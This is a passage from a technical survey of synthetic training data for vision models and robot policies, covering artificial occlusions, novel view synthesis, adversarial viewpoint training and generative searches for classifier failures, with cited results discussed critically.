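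Training on images with black bars raised the overall camouflage score by 5.8 points, 44% of the 13.1-point gain from Qwen's edits. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on partly hidden vehicles, whatever hides them. Black bars achieved 56% of the gain for netting but only 22% for foliage. When Stein and colleagues replaced half of Qwen's edits with black-bar images, the overall score remained 69.9.

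Results for faces are similarly divided. Voo, Jiang and Loy (2022), in *Delving into High-Quality Synthetic Face Occlusion Segmentation Datasets*, trained networks to mark which pixels of a photograph belong to a face. They covered faces with either random shapes in random textures or photographed hands and objects blended in to look natural. On 270 real photographs of occluded faces, one network's overlap score rose from 86.72 without artificial occlusions to 92.84 with random shapes and 94.17 with natural occluders. Random shapes thus gave about four fifths of the natural occluders' gain for that network, and roughly three quarters for the other two. On a second real test set, random shapes slightly outperformed natural occluders for two of the three networks.

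Some kinds of realism can even do harm by reducing variety. In *Humans need not label more humans*, Ling, Huang and Hur (2022) pasted people cut from photographs over other people and tested on real crowded scenes. The basic method raised average precision from 16.6 to 17.8. Matching the size of pasted people to the scene, using cleaner outlines or blending the edges mostly lowered the score by a few tenths. Cleaner outlines, for example, were available for only 15,482 people, compared with 262,465 for the basic method. Because all the pasted people came from real photographs, the experiment tested the realism of the composition and provides little evidence about crude textures.

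Placement made a clearer difference. When Ling and colleagues pasted only one to three people per image, placing them near someone already in the image raised the validation score from 17.9 to 19.1. *CA-Cut* (2025) similarly reports that, for a robot that steers between rows of crops, placing plain masks over the rows reduced average error by up to about 20% compared with placing them randomly. Masking empty pavement would likewise not help the pedestrian detector.

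An occluder's pattern matters as well as the area it covers. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) covered test images with grey shapes. At about 80% coverage, wide bars lowered one model's accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, while fine streaks imitating rain lowered it by 60.2 points. Fine streaks break up every part of a vehicle, whereas wide bars leave whole parts visible. This may be why black bars helped so little with foliage, which is full of small gaps.

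The colour of an occlusion also affects recognition, and people's errors are a poor guide to a network's. *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (King, Aminoff and Leeds, 2026) compared occluding bars in black, in a colour from the object and in a colour from the background. People did worst with background colours, but older convolutional networks did worst with black. Training one such network with masks in colours from the image made it more robust than training with neutral masks, although the test occlusions were also artificial.

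Simple methods of generating occlusions don't always work for real ones. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) tested CutMix in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*. CutMix covers part of a training image with a patch from another and mixes the labels in proportion. It lowered the accuracy of all three networks trained with it by 0.7 to 1.6 points on objects more than half hidden in real video. Black boxes were also too easy as a test. When up to half of the object was hidden, a strong network scored 88.2% with black boxes and 75.1% with real occluders, although blur or crowding may account for part of that difference.

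The evidence supports starting with occluders that are easy to make, vary in shape and overlap the object. Realistic occluders are worth the extra work when the failure depends on what the occluder looks like, as with foliage. Pasting vans cut from real photographs in front of pedestrians is a sensible intermediate step, because the van's pixels are real and the engineer knows exactly which part of the pedestrian it covers.

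### When an occlusion removes the label

An occluded example should keep its label only if the visible part still supports that label. In the earlier example of a van that completely covers a pedestrian, nothing visible does. If one in 50 such vans in real traffic has someone standing behind it, the correct probability of a pedestrian is 2%, but the training label sets it to 100%.

No fixed percentage of occlusion marks the point at which people can no longer identify an object. Kassaw and colleagues asked people to identify real objects of 23 kinds. They were right 94.7% of the time when nothing was hidden, 86.2% when up to half of the object was hidden, and 80.0% when more than half was hidden. Discarding every image in which the object is more than half hidden would therefore throw away many valid failure cases.

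Which part of an object is hidden can matter more than how much of it is hidden. *IPF-RDA* (2025) warns that randomly placed masks may remove the critical areas of an image. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which their adversary hid the wheels of bicycles while the label remained "bicycle", and the detector then classified a wheelchair as a bicycle. Hiding a third of the features was enough to remove what distinguishes the two.

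Simple rules can catch occlusions that hide nearly all of an object. *Pose Proposal Critic* (2020), which estimates the position and orientation of objects, picks a different occluder whenever fewer than 200 pixels of the object remain visible. But 200 pixels are half of a distant pedestrian who fills 400, and only 2% of a nearby one who fills 10,000. Requiring a minimum visible percentage would help with the nearby pedestrian, and a person who hasn't seen the original image can judge the doubtful cases.

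Ling and colleagues delete the label of anyone whose visible part is too small. In detection, an area without a label counts as background. That is correct if the person is completely hidden, but if their legs are still visible under a van, it trains the detector to ignore them. In doubtful cases, it is safer to leave the area out of the loss.

Image editors can also make a label wrong by changing the object. Stein and colleagues flagged about 10% of the edits as faulty, including some that enlarged or removed a gun barrel, and the barrel may be what distinguishes two vehicle types. Removing these images made no meaningful difference to scores, but the scores varied by several points between runs, which could have hidden a small effect. They also did not select edits on which the detector failed. Doing so would tend to raise the share of faulty ones.

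## Generating new viewpoints

A model can fail to recognise a fully visible object seen from an unusual angle. In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. It recognised 85.60% of ordinary photographs in 100 classes, but only 8.98% of renderings that showed objects from the same classes at angles chosen to mislead a classifier.

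Novel view synthesis can produce the missing angles if the generator has some information about the scene's 3D shape. Rotating or cropping a photograph isn't enough, because moving a camera around an object reveals new surfaces and hides others.

### Three ways to synthesise a view

A radiance field usually takes the form of a neural network. To compute one pixel, the renderer follows a ray from the camera through that pixel, samples the field's colour and density at $M$ points along the ray and adds up the colours:

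$$\hat{C} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} T_m\,\alpha_m\,c_m, \qquad \alpha_m = 1 - e^{-\tau_m \delta_m}, \qquad T_m = \prod_{j<m}(1-\alpha_j).$$

Here $c_m$ and $\tau_m$ are the colour and density at point $m$, and $\delta_m$ is the distance to the next point. The opacity $\alpha_m$ is the share of the remaining light that the point blocks, and $T_m$ is the share of all the light that gets past everything in front of the point. Suppose a ray meets the thin edge of a leaf (opacity 0.2), a car door (0.9) and a wall (1). The leaf supplies 20% of the pixel's colour, the door 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and the wall the remaining 8%.

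Fitting the network requires photographs taken from many known camera positions. The procedure adjusts the network until the rendered pixels match those in the photographs. A surface that appears in none of the photographs doesn't affect this match, so the fit doesn't determine its colour or density. When a new viewpoint includes that surface, it may appear as a blur, a hole or a patch of floating colour.

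Gaussian splatting replaces the network with many soft, coloured ellipsoids, each with its own position, size, orientation and opacity. The renderer projects them onto the image and blends them from front to back. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Camera Pose Augmentation for View Generalization in Robotic Policy Learning* that the classical version needs many overlapping photographs, precise camera positions and a separate fit for every scene. Newer versions use a pretrained network to predict the ellipsoids from a few photographs without known camera positions. One of these, GenSplat, took 0.14 seconds per frame, compared with 85.2 seconds for a method that fits each scene separately. Surfaces that no camera saw have no ellipsoids, so new views have holes there, and badly placed ellipsoids may float in empty space.

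Single-image diffusion needs only one photograph and the desired camera movement. The model has learned from other scenes what usually lies behind or beside visible surfaces, and it fills in the areas the photograph doesn't show. The image looks complete, but those areas are guesses, like the back of the car in the earlier example of views from 0° and 30°.

### How VIAT finds and uses bad viewpoints

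Ruan and colleagues named their method VIAT, for viewpoint-invariant adversarial training. It extends ViewFool, a method from 2022 that fits a radiance field to photographs of an object and searches for camera positions from which a classifier fails. ViewFool describes these positions with a single bell-shaped distribution, which covers one bad region well, although an object can have several. VIAT uses a mixture of such distributions and adds retraining:

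1. Fit a radiance field to each object. The data were 1,000 synthetic 3D objects, ten in each of 100 classes, with nine per class for training and one for testing.
2. Learn where the classifier fails. A camera pose $v$ consists of six numbers, three for rotation and three for position. For each object, the search keeps a mixture of 15 Gaussians over poses. It repeatedly samples 100 poses, renders them and shifts the mixture towards those with a high loss.
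3. Draw poses from the mixture and render the object from them.
4. Retrain the classifier on one rendering for every 32 ordinary photographs. After each pass, update the mixture for one object per class and repeat.

The classifier's weights $W$ and the pose distributions $p_i$ work against each other:

$$\min_{W} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{p_i} \Big[ \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p_i}\, \mathcal{L}\big(f_W(R_i(v)), y_i\big) + \beta\, H(p_i) \Big], \qquad H(p_i) = -\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p_i} \log p_i(v).$$

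Here $R_i(v)$ is the rendering of object $i$ from pose $v$, $y_i$ is its class, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss. The inner maximisation searches for poses with a high average loss, and the outer minimisation trains the classifier on them.

$H$ is the entropy of the distribution, which grows as the distribution spreads out. Without this term, maximizing the objective would put all the probability on the single worst pose, and the classifier would train on nearly the same view repeatedly. If $p_i$ could take any shape, the best choice would be proportional to $e^{\mathcal{L}(v)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.01$, the value used, a pose whose loss is 0.01 below the worst pose's gets 37% of its density, and one whose loss is 0.1 below gets less than 0.01%. The term therefore spreads the search over poses that are about equally bad while still keeping it away from easy ones. A mixture of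 15 Gaussians can only approximate this shape.

The mixture did find more varied poses without becoming less effective. Against ResNet-50, a version with five Gaussians caused errors in 91.56% of cases and ViewFool in 91.50%, but the mixture's entropy was −0.69 and ViewFool's was −10.14. (The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative.)

Variety was harder to maintain during retraining. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) warn in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, a longer account of the method, that the pose distributions degrade as training goes on and that the classifier then overfits to a limited range of views. To counter this, VIAT sometimes draws an object's poses from the mixture for another object in the same class. This works because objects in the same class, such as different sofas, tend to be misclassified from similar angles.

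### Rendered views against real photographs

ResNet-50 improved far more on generated views than on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs of objects in unusual poses, from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds.

| Added training images | Ordinary photographs | Generated adversarial views | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.60% | 8.98% | 35.92% |
| Renderings from random views | 85.82% | 33.52% | 36.02% |
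| VIAT | 85.70% | 59.61% | 37.39% |

VIAT gained 50.6 percentage points on the generated views and 1.5 on ObjectNet. Some of this gap is expected because ObjectNet's images differ in more than viewpoint, and training on new angles won't fix errors caused by an odd background or an unfamiliar shape. The standard network got 64% of ObjectNet wrong, so if viewpoint alone caused a tenth of those errors, fixing all of them would add only 6.4 points. The generated views also came from a search for the angles at which a classifier does worst, which the ObjectNet photographers weren't looking for.

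But some of the gain on generated views probably came from the network getting used to rendered synthetic objects, since the test images came from the same kind of renderer. Ruan and colleagues also trained a network on renderings from common viewpoints only, such as a hot dog seen from above. This raised accuracy on the adversarial views from 8.98% to 19.30%, although it added few unusual angles. Renderings from random views brought a gain of 24.5 points on adversarial views but only 0.1 on ObjectNet, which also fits this explanation.

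Results on other test sets lie between these extremes. VIAT gained 10.8 points on ImageNet-V, an older set of rendered views from ViewFool, 8.5 on MIRO, which has photographs of objects taken from all around, and 1.4 on CO3D, which shows everyday objects in video. On real videos from Objectron, the gains for five classes ranged from 0.5 to 5.5 points. The MIRO result suggests that training on rendered views carries over to real photographs when viewpoint is the main variation, though MIRO has only 120 objects. A cleaner test would be to photograph real copies of the training objects from the angles that the search selected. Without such a test, it's hard to say how much of the 50.6 points reflects better recognition of unusual angles.

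### New camera views for robot policies

More recent work applies view synthesis to robots that learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task, and each camera image is stored with the action taken at that moment. The policy learns to predict the action from the image. The images often come from only one or two fixed cameras, and the policy may fail when someone moves them. *InfiNoVA* (Gottam, Rueckert and Dave, 2026) reports that average success across four tasks fell from 65.3% with the original camera to 7.5% with randomly placed cameras.

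Changing only the camera doesn't change what the robot should do. Suppose a cube lies 50 cm in front of the robot's base and the recorded action moves the gripper there. Moving the camera to the left changes where the cube appears in the image, but the cube is still 50 cm in front of the base. The recorded action is therefore still correct for the new image, as long as the image shows the same scene and the action is not expressed in the camera's coordinates. For the pedestrian detector, the class "pedestrian" would also still be correct, but the bounding box would have to change to match the pedestrian's new position in the image.

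Wang and colleagues used GenSplat in this way on a real robot arm with two external cameras and one on the wrist. They recorded 100 demonstrations for each of six tasks and made one extra version of each demonstration, with the virtual cameras rotated by up to 30° and moved forward by up to 6 cm. For the test, they physically moved the cameras by 18–30° and 4–6 cm. They trained the same pretrained policy, π0, on views from several generators and ran 180 trials per generator.

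| Source of added views | Type | Success with moved cameras |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.9% |
| NoPoSplat | Gaussians | 36.7% |
| VISTA | Single-image diffusion | 37.8% |
| InstantSplat | Gaussians | 55.0% |
| AnySplat | Gaussians | 56.1% |
| SEVA | Diffusion | 57.7% |
| GenSplat | Gaussians | 62.2% |

With 180 trials, a difference of about five points could easily be chance, so GenSplat's lead over SEVA is uncertain. Its 13.3-point gain over the baseline with no added views is more convincing. Each type of generator produced results both above and below that baseline, so the type alone doesn't determine whether added views help. Wang and colleagues attribute the two results below the baseline to distorted geometry and rendering artefacts.

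A few extra views seem to be enough. With Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by removing noise, success at stacking blocks under large camera shifts rose from 30% without added views to 48% with one generated version of each demonstration, 58% with two and 64% with three, and was 62% with four. The later versions mostly filled in a range of camera positions that the first had already covered.

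### Added views for a camera that stays put

Extra views can help even if the camera never moves. In *Beyond Viewpoint Generalization*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Diffusion Policy in a simulator and always tested it with the camera at 0°. They added a pair of cameras at equal angles to the left and right. The simulator rendered these views exactly, so the experiment measured the value of the viewpoints without generation errors. The table gives average success over four tasks with 50 trials each. In the last column, each demonstration appears only once, from one of the three cameras, so the amount of data stays the same.

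| Angle of added cameras | Views added to the 0° data | Same amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| ±10° | 29.0% | 26.0% |
| ±20° | 58.0% | 33.5% |
| ±30° | 42.5% | 26.0% |
| ±40° | 40.5% | 23.0% |
| ±50° | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| ±60° | 19.5% | 18.0% |

Replacing two thirds of the 0° images with views from ±20° almost tripled success at 0°, even though it made the training images less like the ones the policy would see. The simulator changed the table's texture at random, and policies trained on one view reacted more strongly to the background. The added views seem to have shifted the policy's focus towards the gripper and the objects. Ordinary image changes such as cropping, blurring or distorting the perspective did not produce a similar gain.

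Wider angles helped less, and Liang and colleagues suggest that very different views are harder for a policy to reconcile. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, since a repeat of the setting with ±10° cameras gave 37.0% instead of 29.0%. But the peak at ±20° recurred in a version that added cameras cumulatively and with another type of policy.

To get such views from a single camera, Liang and colleagues built RoboNVS. It estimates the distance to every visible point, turns the result into a 3D surface and renders this surface from the new angle. A video diffusion model then fills only the gaps. They tested it on a real robot with 30 demonstrations per task and generated views at ±20°, again with a fixed test camera:

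| Training data | Pushing a bell | Moving fruit | Moving Lego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original videos | 5/20 | 2/20 | 1/20 |
| Plus views from EX-4D | 8/20 | 6/20 | 4/20 |
| Plus views from RoboNVS | 14/20 | 12/20 | 11/20 |

EX-4D also fills gaps in a rendered 3D surface, but its videos often showed distorted or incomplete robot arms. Across the three tasks, 37 of 60 trials succeeded with RoboNVS and 18 with EX-4D, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Both generators added two views per demonstration, so the difference must come from what the views showed.

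### Invented content on unseen surfaces

Invented content does much more harm to a robot policy than to a classifier, because an invented cube on a table can make the recorded action wrong.

Gottam and colleagues looked for such errors in images from VISTA, which they had adapted to their own recordings. In a task with a cube and a bowl, VISTA added two sponges from a different task. In another sequence, the bowl disappeared, and eighteen frames later a second cube stood in its place while the gripper held the first. Each of these images kept the action recorded in the real scene, so the training data paired correct movements with scenes that had never existed.

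InfiNoVA avoids much of the guessing by recording every demonstration with five synchronised cameras, spread over about 180° around the front of the robot. It builds a separate set of Gaussians for each moment and renders new views only within the region the cameras covered. This turned 70 demonstrations per task into 7,000 training episodes. With randomly placed test cameras, the resulting policy had an average success rate of 40.5% over four tasks, compared with 7.5% for both a policy trained on VISTA's views and one trained without added views.

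This comparison favours InfiNoVA, because it had four more real cameras. In a test on one task, picking up a cube and placing it, the policy succeeded in 6% of trials after training with one camera, 24% with all five real cameras and 40% with InfiNoVA's rendered views. So the extra real cameras added 18 points, and rendering the positions between the cameras added another 16. This is consistent with the earlier argument that a generator works best when it fills gaps within existing data.

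Standard measures of image quality barely reflected VISTA's errors. On one measure of pixel accuracy, where higher is better, InfiNoVA scored 16.65 decibels and VISTA scored 15.13. A missing cube affects few pixels, but the cube may be the only part of the image that matters for the next action.

The evidence against VISTA comes from studies that propose rival methods. In *Mobile VISTA*, Wistreich, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe earlier VISTA results as promising for external cameras. They expect more trouble with cameras mounted on a robot, because the camera and the visible parts of the robot move together.

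### Moving the robot's base

The recorded action no longer fits if the robot itself stands somewhere else. Suppose a book is 50 cm straight ahead and the robot's base moves 10 cm to the left. The book is now 50 cm ahead and 10 cm to the right, so the original movement misses it by 10 cm. If the base moves by $b$ and turns by an angle $\theta$, a target at $x$ in the old coordinates of the base has the new coordinates

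$$x' = R(\theta)^{-1}(x - b),$$

where $R(\theta)$ is the rotation by $\theta$. A turn of only 5° shifts a target at 50 cm sideways by about 4 cm, enough to miss a narrow object.

MobileVISTA, the method of Wistreich and colleagues, applies this correction to every gripper position in a demonstration. If the robot needs joint commands, MobileVISTA then calculates the joint angles that put the gripper in each corrected position. On a humanoid, this may require bending the torso, which also moves the head camera, so MobileVISTA must calculate the new actions before it generates the new view.

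To make the image, MobileVISTA cuts the robot out of the original picture and uses a depth camera's measurements to turn the rest into coloured 3D points. It projects these points into the new camera view and fills the holes with an inpainting model. It then draws the robot in its new posture from a 3D model. The wrist cameras' images stay the same, since the gripper still follows nearly the same path past the objects.

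In a simulated can-sorting task, only part of this changed. The base started up to 10 cm from its usual position, and each result is the average of three training runs.

| Training data | Success |
|---|---|
| Original demonstrations only | 24% |
| New images with old actions | 3% |
| Old images with new actions | 7% |
| Both new, but robot not redrawn | 31% |
| Full MobileVISTA | 79% |
| Exact images from the simulator, new actions | 73% |

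Adding new images with old actions did worse than adding no data, because the images showed the can from a displaced position but were paired with movements that miss the can from there. The full method did about as well as exact simulator images in this task, but in a pouring task at the same range, it reached 55%, compared with 70% for the exact images.

Wistreich and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations per task on a real humanoid and generated ten displaced versions of each. With its base up to 15 cm from the usual position, the robot trained with the added data put a book on a stack in 13 of 25 trials, compared with at most 2 for any policy trained without it. In a laundry task, the robot trained with the added data sorted at least two of four items in 12 trials, compared with at most 3 for the other policies, but it sorted all four in only 2.

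Training for displaced positions may have made the policy somewhat less reliable at the original position. From that position, the MobileVISTA policy stacked the book in 18 of 25 trials, while the two best policies trained only on the original demonstrations succeeded in 24 and 25. There was no such drop on the laundry task.

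## Searching for inputs on which the model fails

Engineers who suspect that occlusion or camera angle causes failures know what to vary, and VIAT's search over camera poses involved only six numbers. Often nobody knows the cause in advance, so the search has to cover everything the generator can produce.

The simplest search is to generate images at random and keep those the model gets wrong. Suppose half-hidden pedestrians make up 0.05% of the generator's output, as in the earlier example, and the detector misses 40% of them and 5% of ordinary pedestrians. Out of a million generated pedestrians, the detector misses about 50,000, only 200 of them half-hidden. A better search needs fewer images per failure. It also groups failures by cause, since otherwise nobody would notice the 200 among the rest.

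| Search method | Input | Procedure | Output | Main cost | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent search | Training images and a generator fitted to them | Change each image's code slightly and decode it | Clusters of misclassified images | People label every cluster | Stays close to the training images |
| Failure directions | Real images that the model gets right and wrong | Fit a linear boundary between errors and successes | A caption, and images made from it | Labelled real errors | Misses failures absent from those images |
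| Open-ended text search | Class names and a text-to-image model | Generate images, caption the failures, generate again | Captions with high failure rates | Up to millions of generated images | Inherits the generator's biases |
| Search during training | The training set and the current model | Generate more images like those the model finds hard | New training images in every round | Repeated generation | Mistakes wrong labels for hard cases |

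### Latent search with Defuse

Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Defuse*, repaired three image classifiers by searching the latent space of a VAE. The classifiers read handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers in street photographs (SVHN) and 43 types of German traffic sign. The method has five steps:

1. Train a VAE on the classifier's training images and encode each image as 10 or 15 numbers.
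2. Repeatedly add a little random noise to each code and decode the result. Keep the decoded image if the classifier's answer differs from the original image's label.
3. Cluster the codes of the kept images. The clustering method chooses the number of clusters itself, up to 100.
4. Show people ten images from each cluster. If more than half of their labels disagree with the classifier, the cluster counts as a misclassification region and receives the most common label.
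5. Draw 256 new images from each region, give them all that label, and fine-tune the classifier on them together with the original data.

Step 2 relies on the assumption that a small change to the code doesn't change the correct label. In step 4, people test this assumption by judging only ten images per cluster, and the label then applies to 256. On MNIST, the search found 19 regions, so labels for 190 images covered 4,864 training images, although people also had to judge the clusters that were not regions. One region contained thin sixes that the model misclassified as ones. On the traffic signs, the search found 50 km/h signs that the model misclassified as 80 km/h.

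The fine-tuning loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_f),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the original training set, $\mathcal{D}_f$ is the set of generated failures, and $\lambda$ is the mixing weight. As a comparison, Slack and colleagues also fine-tuned on individual failures from step 2, with labels from people but without clustering.

| Accuracy | MNIST | SVHN | Traffic signs |
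|---|---|---|---|
| Failure regions, before | 29.1% | 31.2% | 27.8% |
| Failure regions, after tuning without clusters | 58.3% | 65.4% | – |
| Failure regions, after Defuse | 96.4% | 99.9% | 85.6% |
| Real test images, before | 98.3% | 93.2% | 98.7% |
| Real test images, after Defuse | 99.1% | 92.8% | 97.7% |

The large gains on failure regions are weak evidence that the model was repaired, because the test images came from the same VAE and the same clusters as the fine-tuning images. On SVHN and the traffic signs, Slack and colleagues also multiplied the spread of each cluster by 0.01 so that all its images would have the same correct label, so many test images were probably near-copies of the fine-tuning images. The comparison without clusters has a similar problem, since only Defuse trained on images from the regions used in the test.

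The results on real test images were mixed. MNIST accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but fine-tuning without clusters raised it by the same amount, so the clusters don't explain the gain. The traffic-sign classifier's error rate rose from 1.3% to 2.3%, or about 63 more errors on some 6,300 images. Slack and colleagues call the effects on test performance minor, which seems an understatement when errors rose by about three quarters. A more useful test would have used real 50 km/h signs of the kind the classifier misread.

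Because the noise is small, Defuse searches only among images similar to existing ones. It might find that the pedestrian detector misses someone whose coat is made slightly darker, but it would be unlikely to add a van in front of someone standing on an open pavement.

### Failure directions

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, start from real errors instead. They run the target model on labelled validation images and use CLIP to convert each image into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. CLIP places images and captions in the same space, so a photograph of a white cat lies near the phrase "a white cat".

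For each class, they then fit a linear support vector machine, which looks for a flat boundary with the target model's errors on one side and its correct answers on the other. It gives an image with embedding $x$ the score

$$h(x) = w \cdot x + b.$$

A positive score predicts a correct answer and a negative score an error. Images become harder in the direction of $-w$, the failure direction. Jain and colleagues avoid the target model's own features because a network that has memorised a few rare training images may represent them quite differently from similar test images.

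To put the direction into words, they compare detailed captions with a plain one. Let $r$ be the embedding of "a photo of a cat" and $c$ that of "a photo of a white cat on grass". The difference

$$d = \frac{c - r}{\lVert c - r \rVert}$$

represents what the extra words add. From a list of candidate captions, the method picks the one for which $h(d)$ is most negative and gives it to a text-to-image model. Some diffusion models accept CLIP embeddings directly. With these, rotating $r$ slightly towards $-w$ produces hard images without any caption.

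The method recovered most of the weaknesses that Jain and colleagues had deliberately created. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 20 broad classes, each divided into five narrower ones. They removed many training images of one narrow class from each broad class, such as beavers from the aquatic mammals. The top caption named the depleted class in 80% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

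For the retraining test, they used CIFAR-10 and a classifier trained on only a fifth of the data, so that it would make enough errors. White cats on grass and black dogs were among its weak points. They generated 100 images per class from the hard captions and retrained the classifier's last layer. Accuracy on the real test images closest to those captions rose more than it did with generic generated images. This is direct evidence that aiming at a weakness can help on real images of that kind, although they show the size of the gain only in a graph. Overall accuracy fell:

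| Added images | Accuracy on all real test images |
|---|---|
| None | 79.1% |
| Generated from easy captions | 78.5% |
| Generated from plain captions | 78.4% |
| Generated from hard captions | 77.8% |

Real images selected in the same way did better. On CIFAR-100, Jain and colleagues used $h(x)$ to choose 100 unused real images for each broad class. Adding them raised overall accuracy from 69.6% to 72.0%, while adding randomly chosen images raised it to 71.2%. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different datasets, but it agrees with the earlier results for retrieved images.

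A failure direction can also reveal a cause that nobody would have put on a list of captions. For X-rays without fluid around the lungs, the direction pointed to blurry, dim images. Anterior-posterior X-rays, which hospitals can take when a patient is too ill to stand, made up 60% of the images that the method flagged, compared with 38% of all images in the class. But a single linear boundary gives only one direction per class, so unrelated failure modes may blend together. A failure that never occurs in the validation images cannot affect the direction.

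Chegini and Feizi (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, used a list of possible causes of failure instead of a linear boundary. They asked ChatGPT for backgrounds in which each kind of object rarely appears, then used CLIP to match each misclassified image to one of them. In one example, a network misclassified a wallet in a jungle as a mushroom. They generated five images per failure and retrained only the last layer. They report a gain of about 21% on hard subpopulations across 40 models. Their procedure needs little image generation or training, but someone has to decide beforehand that the background, or another attribute such as colour, is the likely cause.

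### Open-ended search with text-to-image models

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, needed neither real failures nor a list of suspects. They generated images of a class from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and kept those that the target model got badly wrong. A captioning model described these images, and the text-to-image model generated a new batch from each description. A description $z$ counts as a discovered failure mode for label $y$ if

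$$P\big(f(x) \neq y \mid z, y\big) > P\big(f(x) \neq y \mid y\big),$$

that is, if the model fails more often on images that fit the description than on images of the class in general. The last step shortens the caption while trying to keep the failure rate high.

For flies, the search found the phrase "it is on a flower". Adding this phrase raised ResNet-50's failure rate from 0.48% to 4.11%. The model mistook 0.72% of flies for bees, up from 0.0014%, so finding one such image took about 140 attempts instead of 70,000.

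In the full search, measuring how often the classifier mistook plain flies for bees required 1.4 million images, and measuring how often it mistook Persian cats for snow leopards required 9.1 million. These cases are extreme because each concerns one particular wrong answer. For failures in general, Wiles and colleagues estimate that finding each one takes hundreds to thousands of calls to the generator and classifier.

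Finding failures would have taken far fewer real photographs than generated images. ResNet-50 failed on 16% of ImageNet's test photographs of Persian cats, 8% of those of flies and 18% of those of crayfish. On images generated from plain prompts for the same classes, it failed on 0.11%, 0.48% and 0.93%. The real rates rest on few photographs per class, but a gap of 17 times or more is hard to attribute to chance. The gap fits the earlier evidence that generators concentrate on typical examples. But once someone has a description, a generator can produce as many matching images as they want.

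The generator also distorts how often things occur. About 9% of the generated crayfish were blue, compared with an estimated 1 in 10,000 in nature, so a search would devote much of its effort to blue crayfish. The search can also miss common situations. In the automatic search, Persian cats were harder to recognise against a green background, with a failure rate of 0.64%. When Wiles and colleagues tried cats walking in snow, the rate was 8.15%.

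Some generated failures also occur in real photographs. The classifier mistook flies for bees in two of 30 web photographs of flies on flowers, compared with none of 30 photographs of flies in general. Wiles and colleagues then tested 36 other predicted confusions on five networks, using up to 100 web photographs per caption, and six of them appeared. For example, the networks mistook robins for hummingbirds in 10.3% of photographs of robins in flight, compared with 1.1% of photographs of robins in general.

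The other 30 confusions never appeared, with or without the added description. Wiles and colleagues suggest that there were too few photographs to reveal them. That may explain the rare ones, but not the feather boa confusion. ResNet-50 classified 41.7% of generated images of white, fluffy boas as Maltese dogs, so a similar rate on 100 real photographs would have produced about 42 errors. Either the web photographs didn't fit the description or the failure depends on how the generator draws feathers.

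Some failures may also occur because the generator drew the wrong object. In a check of 2,000 images from 200 classes, 1.45% showed something from outside the correct family of objects. This is higher than the failure rate on plain prompts for any of the three animals, so a set of apparent failures may contain many generator mistakes. Of the images that one ResNet misclassified, 78% were also misclassified by a second ResNet trained from a different random start. This agreement doesn't rule out generator mistakes, because an image of the wrong object would count as a failure for both classifiers.

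The retraining result resembles that of Defuse. Wiles and colleagues generated images from captions of ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that classifiers often get wrong, and collected 9,536 that a vision transformer misclassified. They trained the same type of network again with 80% of these images, which made up 5% of each training batch. Accuracy on the remaining generated images rose from 5.60% to 88.11%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 82.57% to 82.11%, a small drop but larger than the variation between five runs. They did not report the retrained network's accuracy on ImageNet-A, an obvious test on real hard cases.

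### Steering generation during training

A fixed set of failures goes out of date as the target model improves, as the frozen adversary did in the occlusion experiments. Search during training avoids this by measuring difficulty with the current model. It needs a signal that rises when an image is hard, and the two usual choices are the loss, $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class, and the entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all classes $k$. They disagree about confident errors, as an invented classifier for cats and dogs shows when the image is of a cat:

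| Prediction | Probability of "cat" | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently right | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Unsure | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Confidently wrong | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.10 |

Searching for high-entropy predictions misses the worst errors, because a model's predictions have low entropy when it is confidently wrong. Searching for high loss finds these errors, but it also finds mislabelled images. If a model assigns "cat" a probability of 0.02, its cross-entropy loss on an image labelled "cat" is 3.91, whether the image shows a cat or the generator has mislabelled a dog.

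A search can generate many images and keep those with a high signal, or it can use the signal's gradient to steer each image while a diffusion model is making it. Steering adds a term to the sampling step described earlier:

$$x + \eta\,\big[s(x) + \gamma\,\nabla u(x)\big] + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi.$$

Here $u(x)$ is the signal and $\gamma$ sets its strength. Under ideal conditions, the samples then follow a distribution proportional to $p(x)\,e^{\gamma u(x)}$. With entropy as the signal and $\gamma = 3$, the unsure image in the table becomes about 6 times as likely relative to a confident one. With loss, the confidently wrong image becomes about 16,000 times as likely relative to the unsure one. Using loss is dangerous because the easiest way to raise it for the label "cat" is to draw a dog. Go describes Longtail-Guided Diffusion, a gradient-based method that uses an estimate of the target model's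 uncertainty as its signal.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GenDataAgent*, steer through captions instead. They first adapt Stable Diffusion to the real training set and train the classifier on real images alone, saving a copy after 10, 20 and 30 passes through the data. Each later round has four steps:

1. Find the real training images for which the classifier gives the correct class the lowest probability.
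2. Have a language model alter their captions slightly, for instance by moving a cat from a couch to a velvet cushion.
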